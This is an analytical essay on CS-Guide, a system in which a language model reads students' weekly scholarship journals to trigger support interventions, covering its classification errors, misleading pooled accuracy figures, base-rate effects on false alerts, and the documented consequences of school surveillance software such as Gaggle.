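Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model reads the journals. The prompt lists 14 kinds of problem, including illness, social isolation and financial hardship, and tells the model to answer "true" or "false" for each. One of the 14 covers mental health and trauma, with bereavement and relationship trouble as examples. The researchers ran the model on their own servers, because a journal can reveal which instructor a student is complaining about even if it contains no names.

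The prompt also includes a sample student who writes of "feeling really anxious and overwhelmed with my workload". The published version has a placeholder where the correct answers for this student would go, so readers can't tell whether the example teaches the model to count anxiety about workload as a mental health problem.

A table of rules, or a classifier trained on hand-labelled records, then turns the language model's answers into interventions. The paper lists 23 interventions, ranging from an email to a referral to the university's Psychological Services. In the rule table, every "true" has its own interventions, and a student with several problems can receive the interventions for all of them. The researchers found the table hard to maintain because changing one rule could disrupt others, so they also trained classifiers that use the grade conditions, the model's 14 answers and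 the week of the semester.

### Mistakes in reading the journals

The researchers describe about ten kinds of error in their first round of tests, mostly without saying how common each one was. In several, the model treated ordinary student life as a problem. It sometimes took "feeling anxious" in exam week as a sign of mental illness, which under the rules leads to referrals to Case Management Support and Psychological Services. It also took plain reports such as "having lots of schoolwork" as problems. A student who mentioned free time early in the semester could be flagged for poor work-life balance and then referred for tutoring and a time management workshop. In rare cases, the model found a problem in an entry that said "no challenges".

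The exam-week error is easy to understand, because students use clinical words loosely. In *Sometimes Stress Is Just Stress*, Gold (2026), a psychiatrist and faculty member, writes that students increasingly describe everyday emotions as diagnoses, saying "anxious" when they are stressed and "depressed" when they are sad. An adviser who knows the exam timetable can allow for this. The researchers also found that the model lacked the context that these were first-year students and did not recognise homesickness and oversleeping as common problems of adjusting to college.

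The model also made errors about timing, such as treating gloomy remarks about future courses as present difficulties. If a student wrote that they were already seeing a counsellor or planning to drop a class, the system could still recommend that step. This might only annoy the student, but it also takes up an appointment or an adviser's time.

In the most troubling example, the model classified a student who "can't sleep due to a death in the family" under work-life balance. Under the rule table, the student would be offered tutoring and a time management workshop instead of case management and psychological services. An evaluation that counted only how many troubled students were flagged would record this case as a success, because the model did flag the student.

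After the first round, the researchers added clarifying examples to the prompt and revised the rules to take more account of grades and illness. They report better results in the second round but give no before-and-after figures for each kind of error. Vague remarks such as "lack of motivation" could still set off the mental health flag.

The list doesn't mention sarcasm or distress hidden behind "it's fine". Perhaps students seldom write that way to the people who run their scholarship. Or the researchers may have missed the same hints as the model when they labelled the journals.

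### How "too much work" becomes advice about a job

The model often took phrases like "too much work" to mean paid work when the student meant schoolwork. The rule table makes it possible to work out what would happen next:

| What the model takes the phrase to mean | What the rules recommend |
|---|---|
| The coursework is too hard, or the student is falling behind | Referral to university tutoring or teaching assistants; help from the scholarship's own tutors or workshops |
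| The student has too many hard classes or activities | Reminder about course-drop deadlines and the minimum GPA (grade point average); advice to put schoolwork or core courses first; referral to tutoring; time management workshop |
| A job is interfering with study | Everything in the row above, plus advice to cut job hours and a referral to the Financial Aid Office and job placement resources |

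If the student only meant that the coursework was hard, the error removes the offer of help from the scholarship's tutors and adds five other interventions, including the reminder about dropping courses. If the student had taken on too many classes, the reminder would have come anyway, so the error adds only the financial-aid referral and the advice about a job.

Advice to work fewer hours is useless to a student without a job, and it suggests that nobody read the journal. A student with a job might follow the advice and lose money they need. *CS-Guide* also mentions employment contracts with severe penalties for reducing hours.

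A student who has just complained of too much work and then gets the reminder about deadlines, along with advice to put schoolwork first, may see dropping a course as the obvious solution, even though the reminder doesn't say to do so. The researchers warn that some scholarships, including large state-supported ones common among these students, don't let students drop below a full course load. In such cases, they write, advice that would normally be appropriate became harmful.

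They don't name the scholarships, but the rules for Bright Futures, a Florida state award, give an idea of the money at stake. According to Florida State University's *Bright Futures Repayment*, almost every student who drops a course has to repay money. A student who doesn't pay can't renew the award, and may also face a $100 late fee and a hold on registration or on their diploma. Renewal depends on hours earned as well as grades, as Florida State University's *Bright Futures Renewal, Reinstatement, and Restoration* explains. An earlier scholarship from the same department offered up to $10,000 a year and similarly required continued full-time enrolment and GPAs above 3.0, according to the FSU Department of Computer Science's *NSF S-STEM Scholarship Program Application* (2016).

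Staying in a course can also be risky, because a bad grade may pull the student below the minimum GPA. For a student who is actually failing, the reminder could be the most useful message of the semester if it explains both risks. The researchers agree that such advice should present options and their trade-offs. But none of the system's 27 features records the terms of a student's scholarship, so neither the rules nor the classifiers can identify the students who would lose money by dropping a course.

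### What a yes or no leaves out

The rules and classifiers receive only 14 answers from the model, not the journal itself. Only one of the answers is about mental health, and "unclear" isn't an option.

In the invented entry about the third all-nighter, the student hasn't really talked to anyone since Sunday, so the model might answer "true" for social isolation, and the rules would then suggest a social event. If it also answered "true" for mental health because of the line about the exam, the rules would refer the student to Psychological Services. A student whose parent had died, or who had written one sentence about low motivation, would get the same "true". If the model answered "false", no later step could recover the doubt that a human reader might have had.

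A trained classifier could correct some of these errors, because the week of the semester is also one of its inputs. If the hand-labelled records contained many false mental health flags in exam weeks, the classifier could learn to recommend fewer referrals in those weeks. But a student whose father died in exam week could have identical features to one who was nervous about statistics, and the classifier would then make the same recommendation for both.

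The researchers recognise the problem and suggest splitting the mental health category, so that a student who needs a stress management workshop gets a different label from one who needs clinical care. Finer labels would help only if the model could tell these students apart, and clinicians often disagree about severity even when they have more text to go on.

Another possible remedy is to show staff the reason for an alert. *EduRiskX* (2026) presents a system that predicts academic risk from students' online behaviour. Staff can see which rule set off an alert, for example four weeks without forum participation, and approve or change the suggested intervention. This works well when the reason is something a computer can count. With a journal, the only explanation would be "mental health: true", and the adviser would still have to read the entry.

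### What the 93% and 97% measure

To test the system, the researchers chose three first-year students from each of the three later groups, nine in all, and used about 1,600 of their grade and journal entries. The training records came from the first group, so these students were new to the system. The main results were:

| Task | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the journals | 93% | 95% | 93% | 94% |
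| Choosing interventions, rule table | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Choosing interventions, best classifier | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |

These scores pool all the categories, and mental health is only one of the 14 answers per journal. If the model raised a false mental health alarm in one journal out of ten, the pooled accuracy would fall by just 0.7 percentage points.

There is also something odd about the table, because accuracy and recall are the same in every row. Let *q* be the share of all answers that should be "yes". With the formulas printed in *CS-Guide*, the errors are the missed "yes" answers plus the false ones:

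1 − accuracy = q × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1/precision − 1)]

For the journals, this gives 0.07 = *q* × 0.119, so *q* is about 0.59. The average student would then have had about 8 of the 14 problems every week, which is hard to believe when some wrote "no challenges". By the same calculation, students would have needed about half of the 23 interventions every week.

A more likely explanation is that the researchers averaged the scores for "yes" and "no" answers, weighted by how common each answer was. Recall then equals accuracy automatically, and a high figure can come mostly from correct "no" answers. These invented counts for 1,000 answers show what could lie behind the result:

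| | Problem present | Problem absent |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers "true" | 60 | 60 |
| Model answers "false" | 10 | 870 |

With this kind of averaging, the counts give exactly the published 93% accuracy, 95% precision, 93% recall and 94% F1, even though half of the model's "true" answers are wrong. The published scores are therefore compatible with a large share of false flags, and that share could be even higher for a problem that few students have. Other counts would also fit the scores, so 50% isn't an estimate of the real error rate.

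The intervention scores are an even weaker measure of how well the model reads. Some interventions depend only on grades or missed reports, which ordinary code extracted without error. Others can follow from any of several readings. For example, the rules refer a student to tutoring for a low grade, poor study skills, hard coursework, poor work-life balance, overcommitment or trouble adjusting to college, so a model that confuses two of these still produces the right referral. But only a "true" for mental health leads to Psychological Services, so a wrong answer there always makes that referral decision wrong.

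The project produced its own reference labels, so the scores show how often the system agreed with the project's reading of a journal. Its members describe their perspective as that of scholarship administrators and faculty, not professional advisers or counsellors. Nobody asked the nine students whether they had felt distressed or whether the advice would have helped.

The paper gives a margin of error of less than one percentage point. That figure can't reliably show how well the system would do with other students, because one person's entries tend to resemble each other and a group of nine may include very few people with a mental health problem. Scholarship students may also differ from their classmates. Scholars in the department's previous programme had an average college GPA of 3.11, compared with 2.45 for all computer science students who entered in the same years (Wang, Whalley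 and colleagues, 2020, *Experience of Administering Our First S-STEM Program to Broaden Participation*).

### The case for reading journals every week

Florida State's computer science department has about 1,400 majors, often more than 350 per adviser, and students can wait weeks for an appointment. The researchers cite a recommended maximum of 250, which comes from work on school counsellors, but figures for universities are similar. In *Caseload Alignment for Holistic Advising and Student Success*, Newkirk-Kotfila (2026) notes that there is no agreed standard, but one report recommends 250 students per adviser at research universities, and the average at public four-year institutions is 286.

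An adviser with 350 students who spent five minutes on each weekly journal would need 29 hours a week. Without automated reading, imperfect as it is, the journals may therefore go unread.

Journals can also reveal trouble before grades do. Wang and colleagues found that many courses gave students little feedback until the first major exam, which could be five weeks into the semester. Struggling students sometimes didn't realise they were in trouble, or felt too overwhelmed to contact the tutor. Of the students who left that earlier programme, 18% had low GPAs, and staff thought they might have kept these students if they could have stepped in sooner.

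Some evidence suggests that contacting students helps. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) describes a large randomised trial in which students with a predicted 31–40% chance of completing their studies were significantly more likely to stay if they received motivational contact. The trial didn't test whether a language model can identify the right students to contact by reading their journals. The same paper cites an argument that the value of such systems depends on whether the intervention works, not on how accurate the model is, and CS-Guide hasn't been tested by that standard.

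Missing reports may have been the most useful signal in the Florida State records. The researchers found that they were strong signs of distress, especially during the Covid-19 pandemic. When staff contacted the students who had missed reports, some took a medical withdrawal and others moved to a computer science degree with fewer requirements. The researchers don't say how many of these students were in distress, or how many had just forgotten.

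The automatic response to missed reports escalates at first. One missed week leads to an email, two in a row add a text message, and three in a row add a phone call and a message to the student's counsellor. After the fourth, the system goes back to weekly emails. This avoids pestering someone who has stopped taking part, but it also means that students who have been silent the longest get the mildest automatic response. Their support then depends largely on what the counsellor did after the third week.

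Counting missed reports doesn't require a language model. A department could ask for a short weekly check-in and follow up when students stop answering, without having software interpret anyone's feelings. The signal would probably be weaker in an ordinary class, where students have less reason to report. In the earlier scholarship programme, staff released part of the money only after students handed in signed grade forms, which Wang and colleagues found quite effective. If a student doesn't send a form they need to get paid, something may well be wrong.

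### Similar systems at other universities

The closest parallel is a proposal from the University of Missouri. *New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-Being* (Tang, 2026) presents TigerGPT, a chatbot that uses language models to interview students and staff about campus life. In a pilot study, 81% of participants were satisfied with it and half preferred it to a traditional survey. Tang proposes passing signs of distress from these conversations to other language models, one of which scores the symptoms in the PHQ-8 depression questionnaire and explains its scores.

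Tang evaluated these assessment models on collections such as recorded interviews and case studies, and the full connection between survey and assessment is still a proposal. Connecting them could lead to mental health assessments that students might not have expected when they agreed to answer questions about campus life. This problem is less acute with weekly scholarship reports.

Several universities already text students automated check-ins from the company EdSights during the semester. One asks, "How are you feeling about the start of the semester?" The answers determine the follow-up questions and can lead to a referral. The University of Hawaii at Hilo reports that 98% of its students take part (UH Hilo, 2025). The Colin Powell School's *AI-Powered Chabot PowellMate Increases Student Engagement* (2025) reports that PowellMate, the version used at City College of New York, connected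 24 students who reported poor mental health to the counselling centre in about eight months.

These systems are in use, but they are weaker evidence about language models than they may seem. Campus Technology's *New Chatbot Zeroes in on Student Wellness and Retention* (2020) describes the original EdSights product as using natural language processing and machine learning, nearly three years before the release of ChatGPT. The universities' descriptions don't establish whether a general-purpose model now interprets the replies. A short answer to a direct question is also easier to interpret than a journal. The 24 students in New York had reported poor mental health, so the system may not have had to infer much.

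Some universities use language models on student writing or in advising without flagging anyone. In *LLM-assisted sentiment analysis for integrated computational and qualitative mixed methods education research*, Gonzalez, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used a model to analyse 151 written reflections from a study abroad programme. They compared the sentiment of students with different identities and experiences, then looked for reasons for the differences. A misread reflection could distort their findings, but the student wouldn't be referred to a counsellor because of it. In *AdvisingWise*, Jiang, Haroon and colleagues (2025) at Tufts University had language models draft replies to students' advising questions under human supervision.

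The EDU Ledger's *The Algorithm in the Advising Office* reports that the risk scores behind Georgia State University's alerts use majors, credit hours, grades, academic progress and financial aid eligibility, but no data on mental health. An adviser then decides whether a student needs a phone call, a meeting, a text or just a routine email. Without emotional information, the system can't mistake exam nerves for an illness, but it also can't detect a student with good grades who writes every week that they have nobody to talk to.

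## Why most alerts about rare conditions are false

Readers can't tell from CS-Guide's pooled scores how many of its mental health flags were correct. Even with separate figures for mental health, another university wouldn't know what precision to expect, because precision depends on how common the condition is in the group being screened (the base rate).

### From 90% and 95% to 27%

Suppose a university screens 10,000 students for a condition that 2% of them have, using a tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Of the 200 students with the condition, the tool flags 180. It also flags 5% of the 9,800 students without the condition, which is 490 people. Only 180 of the 670 flags are correct, so the precision is 27%.

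As a formula, with *b* for the base rate:

precision = (b × sensitivity) / [b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity)]

The same tool gives very different results at other base rates:

| Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |

At a base rate of 2%, higher sensitivity would hardly improve precision. Even a tool that caught all 200 affected students would have a precision of only 29%, because the false flags come from the much larger unaffected group. Making half of the flags correct would require raising the specificity from 95% to about 98.2%.

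The tool classifies 95% of the 10,000 students correctly, so a vendor could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy even though nearly three-quarters of the flags are false. The flags are still informative, since a flagged student is 13 times as likely to have the condition as the average student, and only 20 of the 9,330 unflagged students have it. Some of the falsely flagged students also fall just short of the threshold for the condition. A student who scores 9 on a depression questionnaire with a cutoff of 10 counts as unaffected but may still welcome a call.

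### Why studies flatter a tool

Researchers need enough affected people to measure sensitivity, so they often study groups in which the condition is common. If half of the participants had the condition, the tool in the example would have a precision of 95%.

In the study of unfinished sentences by Lho and colleagues, about 86% of GPT-4o's flags were correct when the prompt contained no examples, but 76% of the patients were above the cutoff for depression. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 18% of flags would be correct at a university where 10% of students were above the cutoff.

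Recruiting outside hospitals doesn't always solve the problem, because people who use mental health apps often have mental health concerns. In *When Users Log Mood After Assessment*, a study of a Saudi app, 81% of the 4,236 adults who had both logged their moods and completed a depression questionnaire screened positive. Few researchers correct for this, but *ASD-FEAT* (2026), which screened infants for autism from videos, did. Its precision fell from about 26% to 12–13% when adjusted to a population base rate of 3.2%.

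The choice of participants can also inflate sensitivity and specificity. A study that compares severely depressed patients with healthy volunteers leaves out mildly unhappy people, who are the hardest to classify. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of programs that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. For self-harm, sensitivity was 82% in studies that compared selected cases with selected controls, but 46% in studies that followed a whole group. Different cutoffs may explain part of the gap, since specificity was 91% in the first set of studies and 95% in the second. But AUROC, which doesn't depend on a single cutoff, was also lower in the second set, at 0.80 compared with 0.93.

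Accuracy is also a poor guide to how many alerts are correct. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, a meta-analysis, reports a pooled accuracy of 80%. If sensitivity and specificity were both 80%, and 2% of the people screened had depression, about 8% of alerts would be correct.

### Thirty entries a year

A weekly journal gives a tool a new chance to be wrong every week. If *f* is the false-positive rate for one entry and *n* is the number of entries, the chance that an unaffected student gets at least one false flag is:

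1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a 5% false positive rate and 30 entries a year, an unaffected student's chance of being flagged at least once is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Nearly 7,700 of the 9,800 unaffected students would therefore be flagged during the year.

*Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result* (White and Algeri, 2023) applies this formula to medical screening. A single mammogram has a false-positive rate of about 5%, but a healthy woman who follows American screening recommendations for cancer and sexually transmitted diseases has an estimated 85.5% chance of at least one false positive in her lifetime.

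Asking many questions about each entry has a similar effect. If each of CS-Guide's 14 answers had a false-positive rate of 1%, and the errors were independent, 13% of the journals by students with no problems would get at least one incorrect "true".

The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that an error one week doesn't make an error the next week more likely. This is doubtful for journals, because a student who writes "will kill me" about one exam will probably write it about the next. In *The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening*, Haug and Coupé (2020) modelled a yearly test with a specificity of 98%, used from age 50 to 74. About 26% of people had a false positive at some point if errors were independent, but about 15% did if people with an earlier correct negative result were less prone to false positives.

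The next table applies three invented patterns to the 9,800 unaffected students. Each pattern has an average false-positive rate of 5% per entry, so each produces 14,700 false flags a year.

| Cause of the errors | Students flagged at least once | Average flags per flagged student |
|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 7,700 (79%) | 1.9 |
| Partly style: 10% of students have a 32% rate, the rest 2% | 5,000 (51%) | 2.9 |
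| Style alone: the tool flags every entry by 5% of students | 490 (5%) | 30 |

If writing style causes the false flags, fewer students are wrongly flagged than if the errors were random, but the same students are flagged repeatedly. Waiting for several flags before acting would therefore not protect them. If a university acted only after five flags, random errors would cause about 150 students a year to reach that threshold wrongly. If style caused all the errors, all 490 wrongly flagged students would reach it, and their records would look like those of students who had been distressed all year.

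Errors can also be consistently more common for one group of writers. *Large language models for depression prediction* (Wang, 2024) reproduces results from Rai and colleagues, who trained older kinds of models on the language of white people. The models' predictions correlated with depression at 0.39 for white writers and 0.13 for Black writers. These figures don't show whether the extra errors were false positives, but repeating the test every week would not average them out.

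### What the Korean diary study found

An early diary study provides real numbers for the formula. *Using Large Language Models to Detect Depression From User-Generated Diary Text Data* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old models, on 428 diaries from 91 users of a Korean app, recruited in 2022 and 2023. The app asked users to describe the day's events, their reflections and the resulting emotions, and then to write freely. Users knew that a psychiatric clinician would reply.

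The reference label came mainly from questionnaires. A diary counted as depressive if, on the nearest date with scores, its writer had scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 (the PHQ-8 plus one question) or at least 8 on a scale of suicidal thinking. If there were no scores, a psychiatrist judged the diary by reading it. The psychiatrist also relabelled some later diaries by high scorers as non-depressive if they contained statements such as "I feel better". In the end, 73 diaries (17%) counted as depressive.

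This table gives published results for four set-ups, then the precision the formula predicts at lower base rates. Fine-tuned models had extra training on some of the labelled diaries.

| Set-up | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision in the study | At 5% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 65% | 38% | 13% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 93% | 76% | 45% | 17% | 7% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 70% | 92% | 65% | 32% | 15% |
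| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned, step by step | 64% | 96% | 76% | 43% | 23% |

GPT-4 flagged all the depressive diaries, but also more than a third of the others. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 3,400 of the 9,800 unaffected students each week. The last set-up was much more precise but missed about a third of the depressive diaries.

These figures may be too favourable. When the psychiatrist labelled a diary by reading it, the label was based on the same words the model was given. The psychiatrist could count "I am very stressed" as a sign of depression, so a model that made the same mistake about a student in exam week would have been marked correct. The fine-tuned models might also have learned to recognise individual writers. Shin and colleagues kept the proportion of depressive diaries similar in the training and test data, but they don't mention keeping each writer's diaries in the same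 set.

The sample is also small. Only 26 of the 85 people who completed the PHQ-9 at the start scored 10 or higher, so the 73 depressive diaries probably came from few writers. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a recent review, still cites the study's sensitivity and specificity to support screening with everyday writing.

A later study, *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026), used much newer models. The researchers asked 108 adults to talk for a minute each day, usually for two weeks, about the day's most significant event. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, rated the transcripts for five kinds of psychological problem, and the researchers averaged the models' ratings.

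For differences between people, these ratings correlated with people's own at 0.42 on average, about the same as the agreement between people's self-ratings and ratings by those who know them well. For one person's changes from day to day, the average correlation was only 0.28. The models did best on negative emotion, with correlations of 0.61 between people and 0.43 from day to day. So they were better at identifying people who were generally distressed than at identifying a person's bad days, which a weekly alert is supposed to catch. Ringwald and colleagues don't report sensitivity or specificity, so their results can't replace those of Shin and colleagues in the formula.

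### Present distress and future acts

Shin and colleagues tried to detect how people were doing at about the time they wrote. A school that wants to prevent a suicide may instead want to know what a student will do later, which is much harder to predict from a text.

*No Transformer Beats Six Covariates* (Kua, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could predict symptoms of depression from essays written 12 years earlier. In 1969, British 11-year-olds wrote about their imagined lives at 25, and at 23 they completed a questionnaire about these symptoms. Four general-purpose models rated the well-being expressed in 7,226 of the essays. Their ratings predicted a positive screen at 23 barely better than guessing (AUROC 0.54 to 0.57). A formula using six facts about each child, such as sex, father's social class and teachers' ratings of behaviour, reached 0.74. But only 17.5%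 of the people it flagged screened positive, because about 7% of the whole group did. The models were small by current standards, and the essays were not about the children's feelings at the time.

Suicide attempts and deaths are difficult to predict even over much shorter periods. Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies, which covered 35 million records and predicted outcomes from 30 days to more than a year ahead. In studies that followed whole groups, the programs identified 45% of the people who later died by suicide and 46% of those whom hospitals later treated for self-harm. For each outcome, they also wrongly flagged 5% of the people who did not have it (a specificity of 95%). At the average base rates in these studies, 6% of the people flagged for suicide later died by suicide, and 17% of those flagged for self-harm were later treated for it.

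Of the people who later died or harmed themselves, the programs classified more than half as low risk. Most of the people they classified as high risk did neither. Spittal and colleagues found the programs no better than older risk questionnaires and concluded that they are too inaccurate to use for screening or deciding who gets treatment.

*The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data*, a review of 104 studies, reports a seemingly more encouraging average precision of 41% among the 46 that gave a figure. Those figures ranged from 2% to 100%, and the studies also predicted suicidal thoughts, which are much more common than deaths.

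Most of the programs in the meta-analysis used health records, so a language model with access to a private journal might have information that they lacked, but the low base rate of suicide would still be a problem. Spittal and colleagues put the yearly rate in the general population at about 0.01%, which would mean one death a year among 10,000 students. A tool with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95% would flag about 500 of those students, with an even chance of including the one who was going to die. Even a tool with 90% sensitivity could wrongly flag only about 1 in 11,000 of the other students if half of its flags were to be correct, and no method in the meta-analysis comes close to that rate.

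A model may still be able to recognise despair, and these results don't justify a school ignoring it. Present distress is much more common than suicide, so flags for it are more often correct. An adult can ask the student about it today, and it is a reason to offer help whatever the student does later. But a flag for distress is far too weak as evidence for an official to treat it as a prediction of suicide.

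### How sure is sure enough

Models differ in how readily they flag a text, even when nobody has chosen a threshold. In *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026), one small model had 90% recall and 56% precision on social media posts, while another had 33% recall and 83% precision. *AI-Powered Early Diagnosis of Mental Health Disorders from Real-World Clinical Conversations* (2025) found that Llama models had recall above 90% but poor precision, and defends such models as a possible early warning. Whether the higher recall justifies the additional false alerts depends on what happens to the people flagged.

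The earlier rule for checking in on a student weighed *M*, the harm of a missed case, against *F*, the harm to a student who is fine. But a response rarely prevents all of *M*, and it can do harm of its own to a student who really is in trouble. It is therefore better to replace *M* with *B*, the net benefit to a student who has the condition. The institution should then act if *p*, the probability that the flagged student has the condition, is high enough:

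p > F / (B + F)

Here are some invented values for two responses, with the total result of using each one for all 670 flagged students in the first example:

| Response | B | F | Act if *p* is above | Total for 180 correct and 490 false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind message | 30 | 1 | 3% | 5,400 − 490 = +4,910 |
| Police visit | 150 | 100 | 40% | 27,000 − 49,000 = −22,000 |

A police visit has a larger *B* than a message because it might interrupt an emergency, but it harms unaffected students so much that it isn't justified at a precision of 27%. A message is worth sending at that precision, and even at the 6% that GPT-4 would have if the base rate were 2%.

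The 40% threshold applies when the only alternative to a police visit is doing nothing. Because the institution could send a message instead, a visit is the better choice only when precision is above about 45%. If a visit does affected students more harm than good, *B* is negative and no level of precision justifies sending the police.

Nobody has measured these values for students, and people will disagree about them. But cost studies show the same pattern. Spittal and colleagues describe a simulation that used a program with 95% specificity to choose people at risk of suicide for extra help. Active contact and follow-up could be cost-effective if the program's sensitivity was at least 17%, while cognitive behavioural therapy, which is more expensive, required at least 36%. Spittal and colleagues object that a program with a sensitivity below 50% misses more people than it finds, and many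 of those it misses could have benefited from the help.

A low threshold has limits even for messages. The tenth message to a student who always exaggerates will probably annoy them more than the first, so *F* rises with repetition. The unflagged students in the first example had a 0.2% chance of having the condition. If a message were harmless enough to be worth sending even to them, the university should write to everyone, and it wouldn't need a model to read their journals.

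The probability that a flagged student is in danger can also change quickly once the student replies. A student who says the line about the exam was a joke and that they have plans for the weekend is probably much less likely to be in danger than the average flagged student. If the student says they intend to end their life tonight, the tool's average precision no longer matters, and an emergency response may be justified.

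## What follows an alert in schools

Nobody has measured how much an institution's response helps or harms the average flagged student. But American schools have scanned students' writing with monitoring software for years, and public records, news reports and a lawsuit document how some schools responded to the alerts.

The error rates of this software don't apply to general-purpose models. A word list may flag an essay because it contains the words "mental health", while a general-purpose model would probably recognise it as an essay and make some other mistake. The consequences of the software's alerts are a better guide, because a principal who is alerted that a student may be suicidal has much the same options whichever program sent the alert.

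### How the software works

In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025) identified 14 companies that sell online monitoring to American schools, and read their websites between February and June 2024. With most of the services, a district gives the company access to students' accounts or devices, software scans what the students do online, and school staff receive an alert with the student's name and the flagged content. Twelve of the 14 companies said they monitored students around the clock.

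Ten companies (71%) said they used AI, and the other four described some automated method without specifying it. Only six (43%) said they had a team of people to review what the software found.

The simplest method is to search for words on a list. Gaggle software in Lawrence, Kansas, searched students' emails and accounts for words such as "suicide" and "bomb", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* (2025). Other software uses a classifier, which learns from labelled examples to sort texts into categories.

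*‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) describes how Gaggle combines a machine-learning program with human reviewers. The program scans what students write or search for on school devices, or on their own devices when they log into a school account. It sends a screenshot of anything suspicious to Gaggle's employees, who alert the school if they think the problem might be serious. If the danger seems imminent, the employees phone school officials. In rare cases when nobody answers, they may ask the police to check on the student. Gaggle monitors more than 5.8 million students in over 1,500 districts (Cai, 2026, *Beyond the Classroom*).

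Human reviewers can remove many alerts. Lightspeed Systems, another large vendor, reports in *Protecting Students in a Digital Age*, a reply to press coverage, that its reviewers evaluated more than 582,000 incidents from January to July 2025. They classed 51,000 as high-risk and 2,555 as imminent, so more than 90% were neither. Districts can choose to do without these reviewers, but their own staff then have to sort the alerts.

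It is unclear whether any vendor now uses a general-purpose model to read students' writing, because "AI" on a company's website could refer to many kinds of software. O'Daffer and colleagues point out that large language models could do this, but don't identify a company that uses one. Gaggle says it builds every model itself, unlike providers that "outsource or rely on generic tools", but it doesn't name those providers and has a commercial interest in the comparison. It also says its models can now detect signs of concern without obvious keywords, so evidence from a few years ago may not describe even Gaggle's current software well.

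Vendors now also monitor what students write to general-purpose models. Education Week (2026) reports that the vendor Securly flagged 2% of students' interactions with AI tools, or more than 24,000 queries. One student had asked a model to help write an email telling their mother about suicidal thoughts. Securly revealed the student's identity, and district officials learned of the problem. Gaggle describes an alert about a message a student typed to a chatbot but didn't send.

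### The records from Lawrence and Vancouver

Companies keep their false-alert rates private, so outsiders depend on districts that track results themselves. Some districts resist releasing anything. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, sued a Texas district for records about its monitoring and lost in the trial court in March 2026.

*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports an Associated Press analysis of data released by the Lawrence school district, covering more than 1,200 incidents that Gaggle brought to the district's attention in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of the alerts to be non-issues, including over 200 false alarms from homework. One student, Natasha Torkzaban, said that Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

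Gaggle's human reviewers had presumably approved these alerts, but they had only the flagged material, not the assignment or the friendship behind it. School officials could find out about both, but only after the alert arrived.

A little over a third of the Lawrence alerts concerned something that officials took seriously. That is better than the formula gives for many tools that search for rare conditions, but it still left staff with about 800 unnecessary alerts in ten months. The figure only approximates precision as researchers use the term, because officials decided what counted as an issue and may have dismissed alerts about students who were unhappy but in no danger. The alerts also covered threats, bullying and images, not just distress.

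The alert count doesn't include messages that Gaggle missed. Smith reports in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that student journalists at Lawrence High School tested Gaggle with messages about self-harm, and it failed to detect them. Smith doesn't say how many messages they tried.

When reporters asked the school district in Vancouver, Washington, what kind of content Gaggle flagged, the district sent links that inadvertently gave them access to almost 3,500 student documents with the names still visible. The files had no password protection. Gaggle had marked over 1,000 documents as possible signs of suicide risk and almost 800 as possible threats of violence. Bryan and Lurye found many serious alerts but also many false alarms, such as an essay about the importance of consent and a silly chat between friends.

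One alert came from the online diary of a gay teenager, who wrote about struggling with homophobic parents and wanting to be themselves. The distress was probably real, so the alert wasn't necessarily a false positive. But the teenager may never have meant the school to read the diary.

Four districts' figures show how differently schools can experience the same product:

| District | Period | Gaggle alerts | What else is known |
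|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | Over 1,200 | Almost two-thirds judged non-issues |
| Vancouver, Washington | October 2023 to October 2024 | Alerts about nearly 2,200 students | About 10% of all students |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | 2023–24 school year | Close to 1,000 | 281 for suicide, 168 for harassment |
| Polk County, Florida | 4 years | Nearly 500 | 72 involuntary hospitalisations |

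At the Vancouver School of Arts and Academics, the software flagged about one student in four. Art and fiction give it a lot of material for false alarms, though these students may also have been more distressed than others in the district. A girl there was called to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene. In Lawrence, students in a photography class were called to the principal's office after Gaggle wrongly detected nudity in their pictures and deleted the pictures from their school accounts. District officials said they later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

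Polk County has more than 100,000 students but averaged about 125 alerts a year. The alert count comes from the district's school safety programme, which may have received only the most serious alerts.

### When the school calls home

A Vancouver counsellor told Bryan and Lurye about receiving three or four alerts a month, and said the district contacted parents immediately in about half the cases. "A lot of times, families don't know," the counsellor said. Contacting parents may be the most useful thing a school can do for many students, since a parent can watch over a child at night and take them to a doctor.

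A call home could have been dangerous for the teenager with the diary. Bryan and Lurye don't report what staff did about that alert, but they found that the released screenshots may have revealed at least six students' sexuality or gender identity to school officials.

The school district in Durham, North Carolina, began a trial of Gaggle in 2021. An LGBTQ+ advocate later told the Board of Education that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. Nothing in the account suggests that the alert was wrong. A better classifier might have led to the same result, because the harm came from what the school passed on. For this student, the net benefit of the response (*B* in the earlier rule) could well have been negative.

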